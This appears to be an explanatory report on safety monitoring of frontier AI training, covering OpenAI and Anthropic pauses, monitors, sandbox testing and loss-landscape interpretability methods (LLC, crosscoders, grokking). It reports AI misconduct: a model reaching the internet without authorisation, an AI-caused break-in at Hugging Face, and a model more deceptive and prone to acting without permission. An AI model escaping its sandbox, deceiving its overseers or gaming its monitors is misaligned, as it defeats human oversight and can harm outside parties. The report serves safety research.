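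Several of the guidelines aim to prevent bad behaviour before a monitor has to catch it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating, and should penalise models that try to exploit them. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model scored on its reasoning could learn to write reasoning that earns a high score, and monitors would then lose a useful source of evidence.

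OpenAI recommends a live monitoring system with high recall, meaning that it catches as many misaligned actions as possible, though usually with more false alarms. A priority alert should reach someone on call and be able to pause the run automatically before harm occurs. An automatic pause would have shortened the delay on 20 September, but OpenAI had expected an automatic stop then too, so the mechanism needs regular testing. Developers should also store the agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can rely on them.

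OpenAI suggests using checkpoints from frontier runs, after a safety analysis, to attack the sandboxes and look for gaps. These tests have to be repeated as the run continues, because a later checkpoint may escape a sandbox that contained an earlier one.

Under one guideline, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set blocking thresholds for that rate. This is close to the kind of trigger that developmental signals might support. A threshold of 10 per cent, for example, would have taken effect during the experimental RL run in which the rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

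These guidelines apply only to RL training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) also covers deployment. It divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. OpenAI also says frontier training should take place without live internet access.

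During training, OpenAI evaluates monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that states its intention to cheat in its reasoning is more monitorable than one that omits it. A fall in monitorability between checkpoints would be a good reason to pause, because the monitor would be less able to catch other problems.

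However, the stage reviews don't by themselves require a test halfway through an RL run, because training belongs to the research stage and the review comes at the end of that stage. It is also unclear how often anyone outside the research teams checks the decisions. OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review them and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

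On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, who could provide a more independent check. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors receive access to checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and other internal resources, depending on what each assessment needs. He welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

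Apollo Research's part of the work gives an idea of what a safety case might contain. Its team will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion, meaning covertly working against its developer.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

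These claims depend on one another, because a clean record in testing and internal use would be much less reassuring if a model could plan subversion without detectable reasoning. Apollo will publish its conclusions, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information.

### The stops and what caused them

| Developer and date | What stopped | What prompted it | Length | Condition for restart |
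|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | Internal use of a long-running model | Unwanted actions during use | Not stated | Tests of new safeguards on replayed situations |
| OpenAI, July | Inference in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet through tools | The break-in at Hugging Face | Varied by workload | A more secure way to run code, then a check of each workload |
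| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL training of its latest models intended for deployment | The break-in and a finding about Astra's cyber capabilities | Two weeks | Stronger, tested research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its largest planned frontier RL run | The same two developments | Still on hold on 18 August | Smaller runs, validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
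| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days, until 1 October | Blocked internet access and tests of containment |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | Release cancelled | None for this version |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pre-training of its next frontier model | A decision to meet a higher safety standard | At least six weeks, from November to January | Enough progress on safety and security |

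The August stops had more than one cause. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI was responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber capability. Astra had played no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI denies that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, but says the incident showed how urgent they were. These accounts don't show whether either development alone would have stopped the training.

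OpenAI acted on the evidence about Astra before it had confirmed the result. This is a good way to use a capability threshold, because a developer that waits for certainty may keep training a dangerous model in the meantime. Although this has been called a "two-week pause", the restart was gradual. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, and it gave priority to safety and alignment work.

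OpenAI ended the September pause after having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixing the previously unknown flaws they found. Exame reports that OpenAI also installed two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the original access. The company considers the protections sufficient but accepts that future models may find other gaps. OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of this pause as a reason for shared standards, since it could not know whether other developers were being as careful.

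In a separate case, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but hoped to start further RL runs from the same base model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to push ahead without permission (quoted in thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

Anthropic planned its delay. Mathur reports that Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up highly restricted computing clusters. It is also assessing whether major algorithmic advances are safe and can be monitored before using them in training. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* adds that the delay could run beyond January if the company isn't satisfied with its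 progress. Outsiders have no published measurement they can use to check that judgement.

Going by the reasons the companies gave, none of these stops followed a warning from the loss, the gradient norm or a developmental signal. Incidents or unwanted behaviour prompted most of them, a capability finding contributed to the August stops, and alignment tests led OpenAI to cancel the GPT-6.1 Astra release. The monitoring system that raised the September alert may have used the model's internal activity, but it was responding to something the model had just done.

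Ordinary training metrics would have been a poor way to detect the incidents. In the example with eight attempts, the break-in raises the average score from 0 to 12.5 per cent, so an engineer watching only the score would see progress. It is unknown whether developmental signals would have done better, since the companies' explanations don't show that anyone measured them on these models.

That may change. The interpretability company Goodfire is one of the four outside assessors, and its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Monitoring training runs is one of the main objectives of its assessment.

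## Measuring developmental stages from the shape of the loss landscape

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a candidate developmental signal with an unusually detailed theory behind it. Researchers use it to estimate a model's effective complexity from how much the loss rises when they perturb the weights. In one small language model, they used the LLC to divide training into five stages, four of which matched changes in how the model made its predictions. Researchers have since tracked the LLC in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In most of those it rose smoothly, with no obvious stages, and it is unclear how well estimates at that scale measure complexity.

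The idea comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are models of this kind.

### Complexity as a volume

A loss landscape assigns a loss to every possible setting of a model's weights. Around a trained model, the loss rises steeply in some directions, while in others it stays flat because the predictions don't change. For example, if the output depends on two weights, u and v, only through their sum, then raising u by 0.1 and lowering v by 0.1 doesn't change the output. The data therefore constrain only the sum of the two weights.

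Singular learning theory measures this freedom by volume. Take all the weight settings near a minimum of the loss whose loss is within a tolerance ε of that minimum. As ε gets smaller, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. If λ is high, the volume shrinks quickly, so the weights have to be set precisely to keep the loss low. The table shows what a single weight contributes to λ when it affects the loss independently of the others.

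| How the loss rises as the weight moves a distance w | Range of the weight when ε falls to a ten-thousandth | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|
| As w² | Shrinks to a hundredth | 1/2 |
| As w⁴ | Shrinks to a tenth | 1/4 |
| Not at all | Stays the same | 0 |

If the loss rises quadratically in each of a model's d weights, as in the first row, the LLC is d/2, and each unused weight lowers it by 1/2. The true LLC does not measure curvature, because a loss that rises as 100w² contributes the same 1/2 as one that rises as w².

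Measuring the shape of the loss landscape could be useful for monitoring because models with the same loss can work in very different ways. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) contrasts a network that has memorised its training data, using a large share of its weights, with one that has found a general solution using few of them. A measure of complexity might distinguish the two even when their loss is the same.

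### Why the preferred solution can change suddenly

The theory's main results concern Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every weight setting and updates those probabilities as data arrive. The probability of a region of the landscape depends on its free energy, F. Lower free energy means higher probability. Without its smaller terms, Watanabe's formula is:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

n is the number of training samples, L is the loss at the region's minimum, λ is its LLC, and the logarithm is natural. The first term penalises errors and grows in proportion to the data. The second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly.

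Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one, but its LLC is 10 higher. After 100,000 samples, the complex solution's advantage from lower loss is 0.001 × 100,000 = 100, and its penalty for complexity is 10 × log 100,000 ≈ 115, so the simple solution is favored. After a million samples, the advantage is 1,000 and the penalty is only 138, so the complex solution is strongly favored.

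The simple and complex solutions are equally probable at about 117,000 samples, and the change around that point is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 100,000 samples, the simple solution is more than three million times as probable as the complex one. At 130,000, the complex solution is about 200,000 times as probable as the simple one. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC is more probable however much data there is. *Patterning* (2026) describes this preference as internal model selection.

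Gradient training doesn't necessarily behave this way. Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, whereas a training run follows one path from a random starting point and may never reach the solution with the lowest free energy. The n in the formula counts independent samples, not training steps. The formula also omits the learning rate, batch size and optimizer, which have large effects on a real run. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) treats Bayesian learning and gradient descent as separate methods and describes Bayesian learning as the best understood for singular models.

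Some evidence suggests that the two are nonetheless related. In 2023, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues studied toy models of superposition, which are small networks that store more features than they have dimensions. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that both Bayesian learning and gradient descent moved these networks rapidly from one way of encoding the features to another, and that the estimated LLC changed suddenly each time. Urdshals and colleagues add that under both methods the loss fell as the LLC rose, as the trade-off predicts. They regard the Bayesian result as well explained and the gradient result as an observation without a theory yet.

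### Estimating the LLC from a checkpoint

Nobody can measure a volume in billions of dimensions directly. Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed a practical estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), and most later work uses a version of it:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss over nearby weight settings − loss at the checkpoint)

The nearby settings come from a localised posterior, a probability distribution that favours low loss and stays close to the checkpoint's weights w*:

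p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

β, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the distribution favours low loss. γ, the localisation strength, controls how strongly it favours weights near the checkpoint. If a checkpoint's loss is 3.0, the average over nearby settings is 3.6 and nβ is 21.7, the estimate is 21.7 × 0.6 ≈ 13. A model with more freedom in its weights would show a smaller rise in loss and therefore a lower estimate.

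To draw the nearby settings, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise. A chain starts at the checkpoint and repeatedly changes the weights by:

Δw = −(ε/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + random noise with variance ε

Here ε is the step size, not the loss tolerance. The first term in the brackets pushes the weights towards lower loss on a random batch, the second pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise moves them randomly to nearby values. Each step gives one draw. If the chain needs time to settle, the software usually discards some early draws. It then averages the loss over the remaining draws in each chain, and then over several independent chains.

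| | Hoogland and colleagues, language model | Hoogland and colleagues, regression model | Urdshals and colleagues, Pythia models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 million | 50,000 | 14 million to 6.9 billion |
| Chains | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000, first 1,000 discarded | 200, or 100 from 1 billion parameters |
| Step size | 0.001 | 0.0003 | From 0.001 down to 0.000003 |
| Batch size | 100 | 1,024 | 32 |

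Bad sampler settings usually show up in a trace, a plot of the running estimate against the number of steps. In a healthy trace, the estimate rises at first and then levels off at similar values across chains. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate diverges. If the step size is too small, the estimate is still climbing when the chain ends. If the localisation is too weak, the chain moves to a nearby solution with lower loss and the estimate falls. It can then turn negative, which makes no sense for a volume exponent.

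If localisation is too strong, the draws mostly reflect the pull towards the checkpoint, and this problem is harder to notice. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), Einar and Jasmina Urdshals describe the aim as sampling an area large enough to capture the volume of the minimum without including neighbouring minima.

Small differences in settings matter to anyone repeating this work. Hoogland and colleagues give the localisation strength for their language model as 100 in the text but 200 in a table. With their step size, the pull would remove 5 per cent of the distance from the checkpoint at each step if the strength were 100, and 10 per cent if it were 200.

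Another recommendation is to reuse the same random noise and batches at every checkpoint, which makes the LLC curve smoother without changing its overall shape. Operators should test the settings on early checkpoints as well as the last one, since a chain that is stable at the end of training may diverge at an earlier checkpoint.

Even a well-behaved estimate may be far from the true LLC. The choice of β affects the estimate in practice, although in theory the factor nβ at the front should cancel its effect. Urdshals and colleagues found that the theoretically recommended value did not give stable estimates for their models. They cite a proof in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) that the temperature determines how fine a detail of the landscape the estimate can resolve. They therefore compare checkpoints of the same model with the settings held fixed, and assume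 that any bias stays about the same throughout training.

Localisation also makes the estimate depend on curvature. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for a purely quadratic loss. In the notation used here, a direction with curvature h contributes:

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

The true contribution is ½ for any positive h. But with an nβ of 30 and a γ of 300, the values Urdshals and colleagues used, a direction with a curvature of 10 contributes only 0.25, and one with a curvature of 1 contributes about 0.05. If training made the second direction ten times steeper, the estimate would rise although the true LLC had not changed. (Their sampler also adapts its step size to each weight, which the formula leaves out.)

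The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, but a checkpoint from the middle of training isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates when the localisation was strong enough. They call the reason an open problem and speculate that the estimator may in effect measure a different landscape where the current weights are at rest.

### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of public text. The model consisted almost entirely of attention heads, the parts of a network that determine which earlier tokens it uses. The researchers chose this design because earlier work had shown that such models learn to continue repeated patterns.

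They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout the run, smoothed the curve, and used its plateaus, where the LLC briefly stopped changing, as the boundaries between stages.

| Stage | Steps | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
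| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads develop |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | None identified |

At the end of LM1, the model's predictions were close to the best possible from bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens), and its score on a bigram test was within 0.3 of the theoretical minimum. During LM2, it became much better at predicting the last token of common sequences of three or four tokens. Removing the model's information about position made almost no difference to the loss during LM1 but raised it from LM2 onwards.

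The heads that develop in LM3 and LM4 work together. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model reads as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it, which lets the model record that "urs" followed "D". When "D" appears again, an induction head uses this record to find the earlier occurrence and raise the probability of "urs". The model can therefore predict a name that was not in its training data, provided the name appeared earlier in the text.

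Hoogland and colleagues measured how well the model used earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The gap widened as the induction heads formed and the model made better use of the earlier text.

The LLC fell during LM3. The usual Bayesian trade-off favors increasingly complex solutions as data accumulate, so it doesn't predict this fall. A lower LLC would reduce the free energy if the loss stayed the same, but nobody has fully explained why the LLC fell at that point.

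### A change in robustness that the loss missed

The second model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned in-context linear regression. Each input was a series of noisy examples of a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the answer to the next example. The rule changed from one series to the next, so the model had to work it out from the examples instead of memorising it.

The LLC again divided training into five stages. Until about step 1,000, the model ignored the examples and predicted values close to zero, the best guess without knowing the rule. It learned to use the examples between steps 1,000 and 40,000. The ends of these two stages were also clearly visible in the loss, so the LLC added little there.

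The next two stages, from step 40,000 to 320,000, are more interesting for safety. The model kept improving on ordinary inputs but got worse on inputs much larger than usual. The LLC fell markedly over the same period, and many weights in the model's last normalisation step shrank to zero. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that these weights explain part of the fall, because the output had become insensitive to many parameters.

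Here, the loss on typical data was improving while the model became less reliable on unusual data. A team watching only the loss would have missed the problem. A falling LLC would have given the team a reason to investigate, but it would not have identified the problem. That still required testing the model on unusual inputs, and a team that ran such a test at every checkpoint would not have needed the LLC to find the weakness.

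Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with standard measures of curvature on this model. The curvature measures missed three of the four boundaries that the LLC marked. At about step 20,000, for instance, curvature began to fall while the LLC was still rising.

### What the LLC found by itself

The researchers identified the stage boundaries from the LLC curve, without reference to the model's behaviour. A program can find these boundaries once someone chooses the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for a plateau, and whether to measure progress in steps or in the logarithm of steps. The researchers explained the stages afterwards by looking for changes that coincided with the boundaries.

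This order leaves some room for chance, because a network changes in many ways early in training and a researcher who tries enough measurements will probably find one that changes during any given stage. A stricter test would fix the measurements and the rule for setting stage boundaries before training began, then count both the known changes that the LLC detected and those it missed.

The induction heads are the best evidence because they did not depend on such a search. Earlier work had already established how they form in models of this design and how to measure them. Without using that knowledge, the LLC curve separated the stages in which the heads developed from the rest of training, and the loss did not clearly show those boundaries.

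Hoogland and colleagues trained the language model from five random starts, with the data in a different order each time, and stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in every run. The regression model's five stages also appeared in all five of its runs. But the runs in each group shared an architecture and a type of data, and Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that other transformers will develop in the same way.

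In three of the five runs, the LLC split LM5, the last stretch of training, into further stages, but the researchers found no significant change in the model's behaviour or structure there. The extra boundaries may be false alarms, since the estimates were noisy late in training, or the model may have changed in a way that none of the measurements covered. A team using the LLC to decide when to investigate would have had to do so without knowing which.

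Important changes can also begin before the LLC marks a boundary. During LM2, the heads that would later form the induction mechanism had already started to exchange information, although this was not yet visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The published boundaries are also easier to find after a run than during it, because the smoothing uses checkpoints from both sides of each plateau. A team that had only reached step 8,500 could not have known that the curve was about to turn.

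### Susceptibilities

A single number for the whole model can show that something changed but not what. Susceptibilities break the measurement down by component and by token. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, define the susceptibility of a component C for a token y in a context x as:

χ = −Cov(rise in overall loss when only C's weights move, loss on y − average loss)

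The covariance is computed over perturbed weights like those used for the LLC. The susceptibility is negative if perturbations to an attention head that harm the model overall also make a particular token less likely, in which case the head probably helps predict that token. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely.

Wang and colleagues applied this to the language model from the previous experiments. It has 16 attention heads, so each token in its context gets a list of 16 susceptibilities. For each of four checkpoints (steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900), they used a program to draw a map that places tokens with similar lists close together, then compared the maps.

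At step 900, the heads reacted to tokens in nearly the same way. A single pattern accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation between tokens, and different kinds of token were mixed on the map. The kinds separated quickly over the next two stages. Repeated sequences then formed a distinct region as the induction heads developed, consistent with the earlier results.

The maps also showed a group of spaces and line breaks separating from the main body. Wang and colleagues call this group the spacing fin and link it to a mechanism for counting spacing tokens. Nobody had noticed it before, though researchers had already studied this model closely. It is a better example of discovery than the induction heads because no one was looking for it. However, the researchers coloured the map using eight token categories from earlier work, including spacing, and the structure might have been harder to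 recognise without those categories.

With only four checkpoints, the maps can't show exactly when the change happened. They are more useful for interpreting a change once another signal has located it. Three further runs of the model produced similar maps.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the method to the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. It maps 780,000 tokens in context and finds clusters for hundreds of patterns in ordinary language, mathematics and code, a structure that persists in models of other sizes. A safety team might look for new clusters that involve a hazardous subject, though a cluster would show only that the model processes certain tokens similarly, not that it can carry out a dangerous task.

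### The LLC in models with billions of parameters

Urdshals and colleagues tracked the LLC in Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared to have become unstable. The LLC rose smoothly in every model above 70 million parameters. Ji and colleagues mention that others have applied these methods to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores the answers of other models, but they don't say whether those researchers followed the model through training.

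A smooth curve could mean that larger models develop gradually, with so many small changes overlapping that none stands out. It could also result from the choice of checkpoints, because the LLC series starts after Pythia's closely spaced early checkpoints and so misses the fastest changes. Or the estimator may be too crude to detect a stage in models of this size.

The LLC can give a misleading signal. Its estimate for the smallest Pythia model was extremely high at step 90,000, and Urdshals and colleagues suspected unstable training. A team that saw such a jump during a run would first have to check for an engineering fault, as it would with a loss spike.

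Researchers checked their estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) independently by rounding each model's weights to fewer possible values, which compresses the model. According to the theory, a model with a higher LLC needs more precise weights, so it should tolerate less rounding. They counted how many values each checkpoint needed to keep the rise in loss below 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number increased almost linearly with the LLC (R² of at least 0.98).

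The result suggests that the estimates contain information about how precisely a model's weights are set. It is weaker evidence that the LLC can detect a stage, because both quantities mostly rose during training, and two steadily rising curves will correlate closely even if neither responds to a particular new skill. The fits also left out some checkpoints.

Another concern is the size of the estimates, which are in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. With nβ at 30, an estimate of 100 means the disturbed models' average loss was about 3.3 higher than the checkpoint's, which makes the typical probability of the correct token about 28 times lower. Models disturbed that much make very different predictions from the original, so the estimate may be a poor measure of how the checkpoint's weights can change without affecting what it does.

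Ji and colleagues make this objection. They say that standard localisation lets the draws move each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions, and that localisation strong enough to preserve the predictions leaves an estimate that reflects only the pull towards the checkpoint. They therefore disturbed one component at a time and kept only the disturbances that preserved the model's predictions.

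The researchers tested this method on all 154 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the task of closing nested brackets correctly. Because bracket matching has a known solution, they could identify the responsible components independently, by removing or altering their outputs and measuring the effect. They could then check whether the landscape around each of the model's 144 components changed when that component became more important to the task.

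Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the Fisher trace, a measure of curvature, correlated moderately with changes in the components' importance (median correlation 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so the Fisher trace is better at showing that the model is changing than at identifying the component responsible. A second measure, closer to the LLC because it counts the directions that the data constrain, was more informative about individual components, but it did not track the growth of a bracket-matching component after it had formed.

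A curvature measure worked here but failed in the small regression model. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which result is more typical, but anyone proposing to monitor the LLC should compare it with curvature on the same checkpoints. If curvature gives the same warning, the more complicated LLC estimate may not be worth computing.

Bracket matching is also a limited test of whether the LLC can detect a sudden change, because the model learned the skill gradually and never fully. At the end of training, it chose the correct closing bracket at 59.5 per cent of tested positions. When it was wrong, it usually chose an opening bracket, which was often a legal continuation too.

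The evidence from larger models so far concerns pre-training. Urdshals and colleagues say that their framework does not yet explain the abilities a model gains from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (RL). In an RL run, the model's behaviour changes the data it learns from, so an LLC estimated on a fixed set of ordinary text might fail to detect the change a safety team most needs to see.

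## Measuring developmental change in representations and behaviour

The LLC describes the loss landscape around a model but gives little idea of what the model has learned. Other developmental signals come from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output, or from its answers to tests. These are easier to interpret, but a team usually has to decide beforehand what to look for. In one toy network, researchers could trace an ability forming thousands of steps before test scores improved. In language models, nearly all the evidence for such early signals comes from analysing finished runs.

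| Signal | What a team must know beforehand | Timing relative to the behaviour | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of a known circuit | How the finished circuit works | Led by up to 8,000 steps | One-layer network |
| Similarity of activations between checkpoints | Which inputs to use | Changed along with accuracy, then kept changing | About 1 billion parameters |
| Features matched across checkpoints | A task and the checkpoints to compare | Found afterwards | About 1 billion parameters |
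| Change point in a test score | The test | Lagged, because it needs later scores | A model trained on 100 million words |
| Movement along a trait's direction | A description of the trait | Correlated with the behaviour, with no lead established | About 8 billion parameters |
| Turns in the path of fine-tuned weights | Nothing about the behaviour | Coincided in one study, unrelated in another | At least 14 billion parameters |

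### A network that learns to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 30 is 130, so the answer is 17. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

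The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not seen. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

To find out what had changed, they worked out how the finished network did the sum. It had learned a circuit, a group of components that together carry out one computation. The circuit treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds numbers by adding angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113. The network computes the sine and cosine of this angle, does the same for b, and combines them with identities such as:

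cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Each possible answer c then gets a score of roughly:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

When c is the correct answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1. With only one frequency, some wrong answer would score 0.998, just below the right answer's 1. The network used five frequencies. If they are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

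Nanda and colleagues then reanalysed the run using two progress measures, which track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the network's output, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the output, so it rises as the network shifts from relying on memorised answers to relying on the circuit.

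| Steps | Inside the network | Ordinary losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | Training loss falls, test loss stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circuit forms: excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall | Both stay flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised solution fades | Test loss drops suddenly |

The progress measures changed well before the test loss, but nobody could have used them during that run, because calculating them requires knowing the five frequencies that the finished network used. Measures that can be calculated with less knowledge of the network gave less useful warning. One tracked how concentrated the weights were in a few frequencies, without specifying which, and rose sharply only in the last phase, when the test loss was already dropping. The overall size of the weights, which can be measured without any knowledge of the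 circuit, did fall while the circuit formed, but an engineer could not have told from this what the network was learning.

A developer could analyse one model fully and then look for the same circuit in its successor, provided the successor solved the task in the same way. Even then, the timing of the jump would be uncertain, since Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict it.

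Grokking also depends on the training set-up. The network grokked only with some form of regularisation, such as weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero. With enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, cautions that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to large-scale pre-training, which uses far more data and fewer passes over it.

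Similar cases occur in language models. In work described by Barez and colleagues, Angelica Chen and colleagues found that attention heads began to follow grammatical structure before a model's score on a grammar test improved. Suppressing that structure delayed the improvement, which is better evidence of a causal link than the order of events alone. Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues found that circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge had plateaued, just before it improved rapidly.

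*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a related result. A model learning new facts first formed a rough circuit whose layout changed quickly. The layout then settled, and further training mostly made the circuit more efficient. To watch for this during a run, a team would have to choose which facts to trace.

### Comparing the internals of checkpoints

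A simpler approach is to give successive checkpoints the same inputs and compare their activations. If a and b are the activations of two checkpoints, their cosine similarity is:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means the two sets of activations point in the same direction. A sudden fall between neighbouring checkpoints suggests the model has reorganised how it processes the inputs. The team needs to choose the inputs and the layer but doesn't need to know the circuit.

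*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared changes in activations with changes in subject-verb agreement accuracy during the training of three open models with about a billion parameters each (Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B). Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and its activations changed markedly over the same period. There was also a smaller change at 1 billion tokens, when the model had learned some easier cases but not yet sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb.

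If the K2-Horizon flagship learned grammar as early as Pythia did, the whole transition was over before its first checkpoint, at 8.4 billion tokens. Dangerous capabilities probably appear much later than basic grammar, so the lack of earlier checkpoints matters less for them.

OLMo's activations, by contrast, kept changing until the end of a 3-trillion-token run, although its accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the way through. BLOOM's activations also kept changing after its accuracy levelled off. The models may have been learning things that a grammar test couldn't detect, or finding new ways to do what they already could. Barez and colleagues note that the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists. An alarm based only on activation similarity could therefore go off repeatedly without any change in behaviour.

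To see what had changed, Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders. A crosscoder breaks activations down into features, which are recurring patterns that researchers can often interpret, such as one that responds to plural nouns. Older methods trained a separate set of features for each checkpoint, so there was no direct way to match them. A crosscoder learns one shared set for several checkpoints:

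f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Here x_c is the activation at checkpoint c, and f lists the strength of each shared feature. The matrices E_c and D_c translate between that checkpoint's activations and f, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstructions x̂_c and penalises using many features at once. The crosscoders in this study had 16,384 features and were trained on activations from 400 million tokens of text.

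The researchers then estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the correct word at each checkpoint, and expressed this as a share of the feature's total effect across checkpoints. For example, a feature for plural nouns referring to people had 2 per cent of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 68 per cent at 4 billion and 30 per cent at 286 billion. Early features tended to respond to particular word fragments and later ones to broader categories.

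However, the team chose these checkpoints because accuracy and activations had already changed, so they used the crosscoder to explain transitions that other measurements had found. A developer could instead compare each new checkpoint with an older one and look for new features, but someone would still have to work out what those features meant. The method for measuring a feature's importance also requires a task with a correct and an incorrect next token, so it suits grammar much better than a long cyber attack.

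Crosscoders also lose some information. Replacing activations with their reconstructions increased the model's loss, mostly by less than 0.2. An increase of 0.2 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 18 per cent. The lost information could include a feature that matters only for a rare skill.

### Finding the turning point in a test score

Change-point detection estimates when the pattern in a series of measurements changes. It doesn't require understanding the model's internals, but someone must first choose a test.

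Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a model of Meta's OPT design on 100 million words and tested its checkpoints on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. Each test has 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The researchers measured the gap in perplexity between the two, which should become negative as the model learns to prefer the grammatical sentence. One of their detectors, a version of a method called CUSUM, calculates for each checkpoint t:

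Dₜ = |average gap after t − average gap up to t|

The checkpoint with the largest D is the estimated change point. If the gaps at six checkpoints are 0, 0.1, 0, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.4, D is largest after the third, where the average gap drops from about 0.03 to −0.5.

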